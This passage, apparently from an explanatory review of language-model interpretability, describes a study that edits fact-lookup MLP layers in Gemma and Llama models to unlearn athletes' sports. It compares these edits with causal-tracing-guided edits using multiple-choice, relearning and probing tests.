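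### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the choice of localisation method matters. They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide. They suggest that methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to find the parts that extract an answer from the subject's vector and pass it on. Editing those parts may hide the old answer but leave it in the vector, so the model could still give it when asked another kind of question. They therefore edit the earlier MLP layers that add the fact to the vector.

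They ran their main test on three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using the athletes and sports from *Fact Finding*. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For comparison, they selected the same number of parameters with causal tracing and also tried random components and the whole model.

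They then fine-tuned only the selected components to give 16 or 64 athletes one of the other two sports. The training also included other athletes and ordinary text, to limit the damage to the rest of the model. Three further tests checked whether the original sport had really gone:

1. **Multiple choice.** The models had to choose an athlete's sport from four options. Models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport far more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%. They also chose the original sport least often.
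2. **Relearning.** The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits in the lookup layers.
3. **Probing.** After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport of almost all the edited athletes in the early layers. After edits in the lookup layers, they found it least often.

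These tests are much stricter than the rewrite score because they check for the old answer in a different format and inside the network. The rewrite score measures only success on the original prompt, so it could miss the differences these tests revealed.

The probing result is partly to be expected, because the researchers chose the lookup layers with the same kind of probe, and editing the layers where a probe begins to recognise the sport is likely to disrupt it. Multiple choice and relearning are more independent tests, but the relearning result doesn't necessarily mean that the fact is gone. With only three sports, a model that had lost all information about an athlete would guess correctly about a third of the time. The score of 20% is lower, which suggests that the false sport was still influencing the answers.

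The advantage was also smaller in a second task, in which the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or American football player to golf. Most methods did about equally well, with the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple choice. The model could learn a general rule that replaces one sport with golf, without changing what it has stored about each athlete.

On CounterFact, the researchers couldn't train probes the same way, because the facts have too many different answers. They used a form of activation patching to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, then searched for the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components. Edits in these layers again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and other wordings. Relearning wasn't useful for comparing the methods on this dataset, because the models regained almost none of the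 original answers, whichever components had been edited.

The findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether the tracing effect for a particular fact predicts the best layer for editing it. On the sports task, Guo and colleagues chose one set of lookup layers for each model and used it for all the athletes. Their results support choosing which layers to edit by their role, but don't show that we can find the best place for each fact separately. Because they changed whole MLP layers, the results also don't identify individual neurons that store an athlete's sport.

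Edits in the lookup layers might leave a second path intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the edited models, the second paths that Hochman and colleagues found ended around layer 14 on average. Running their search on a model before and after an edit would show whether its deeper layers can still produce the original answer.
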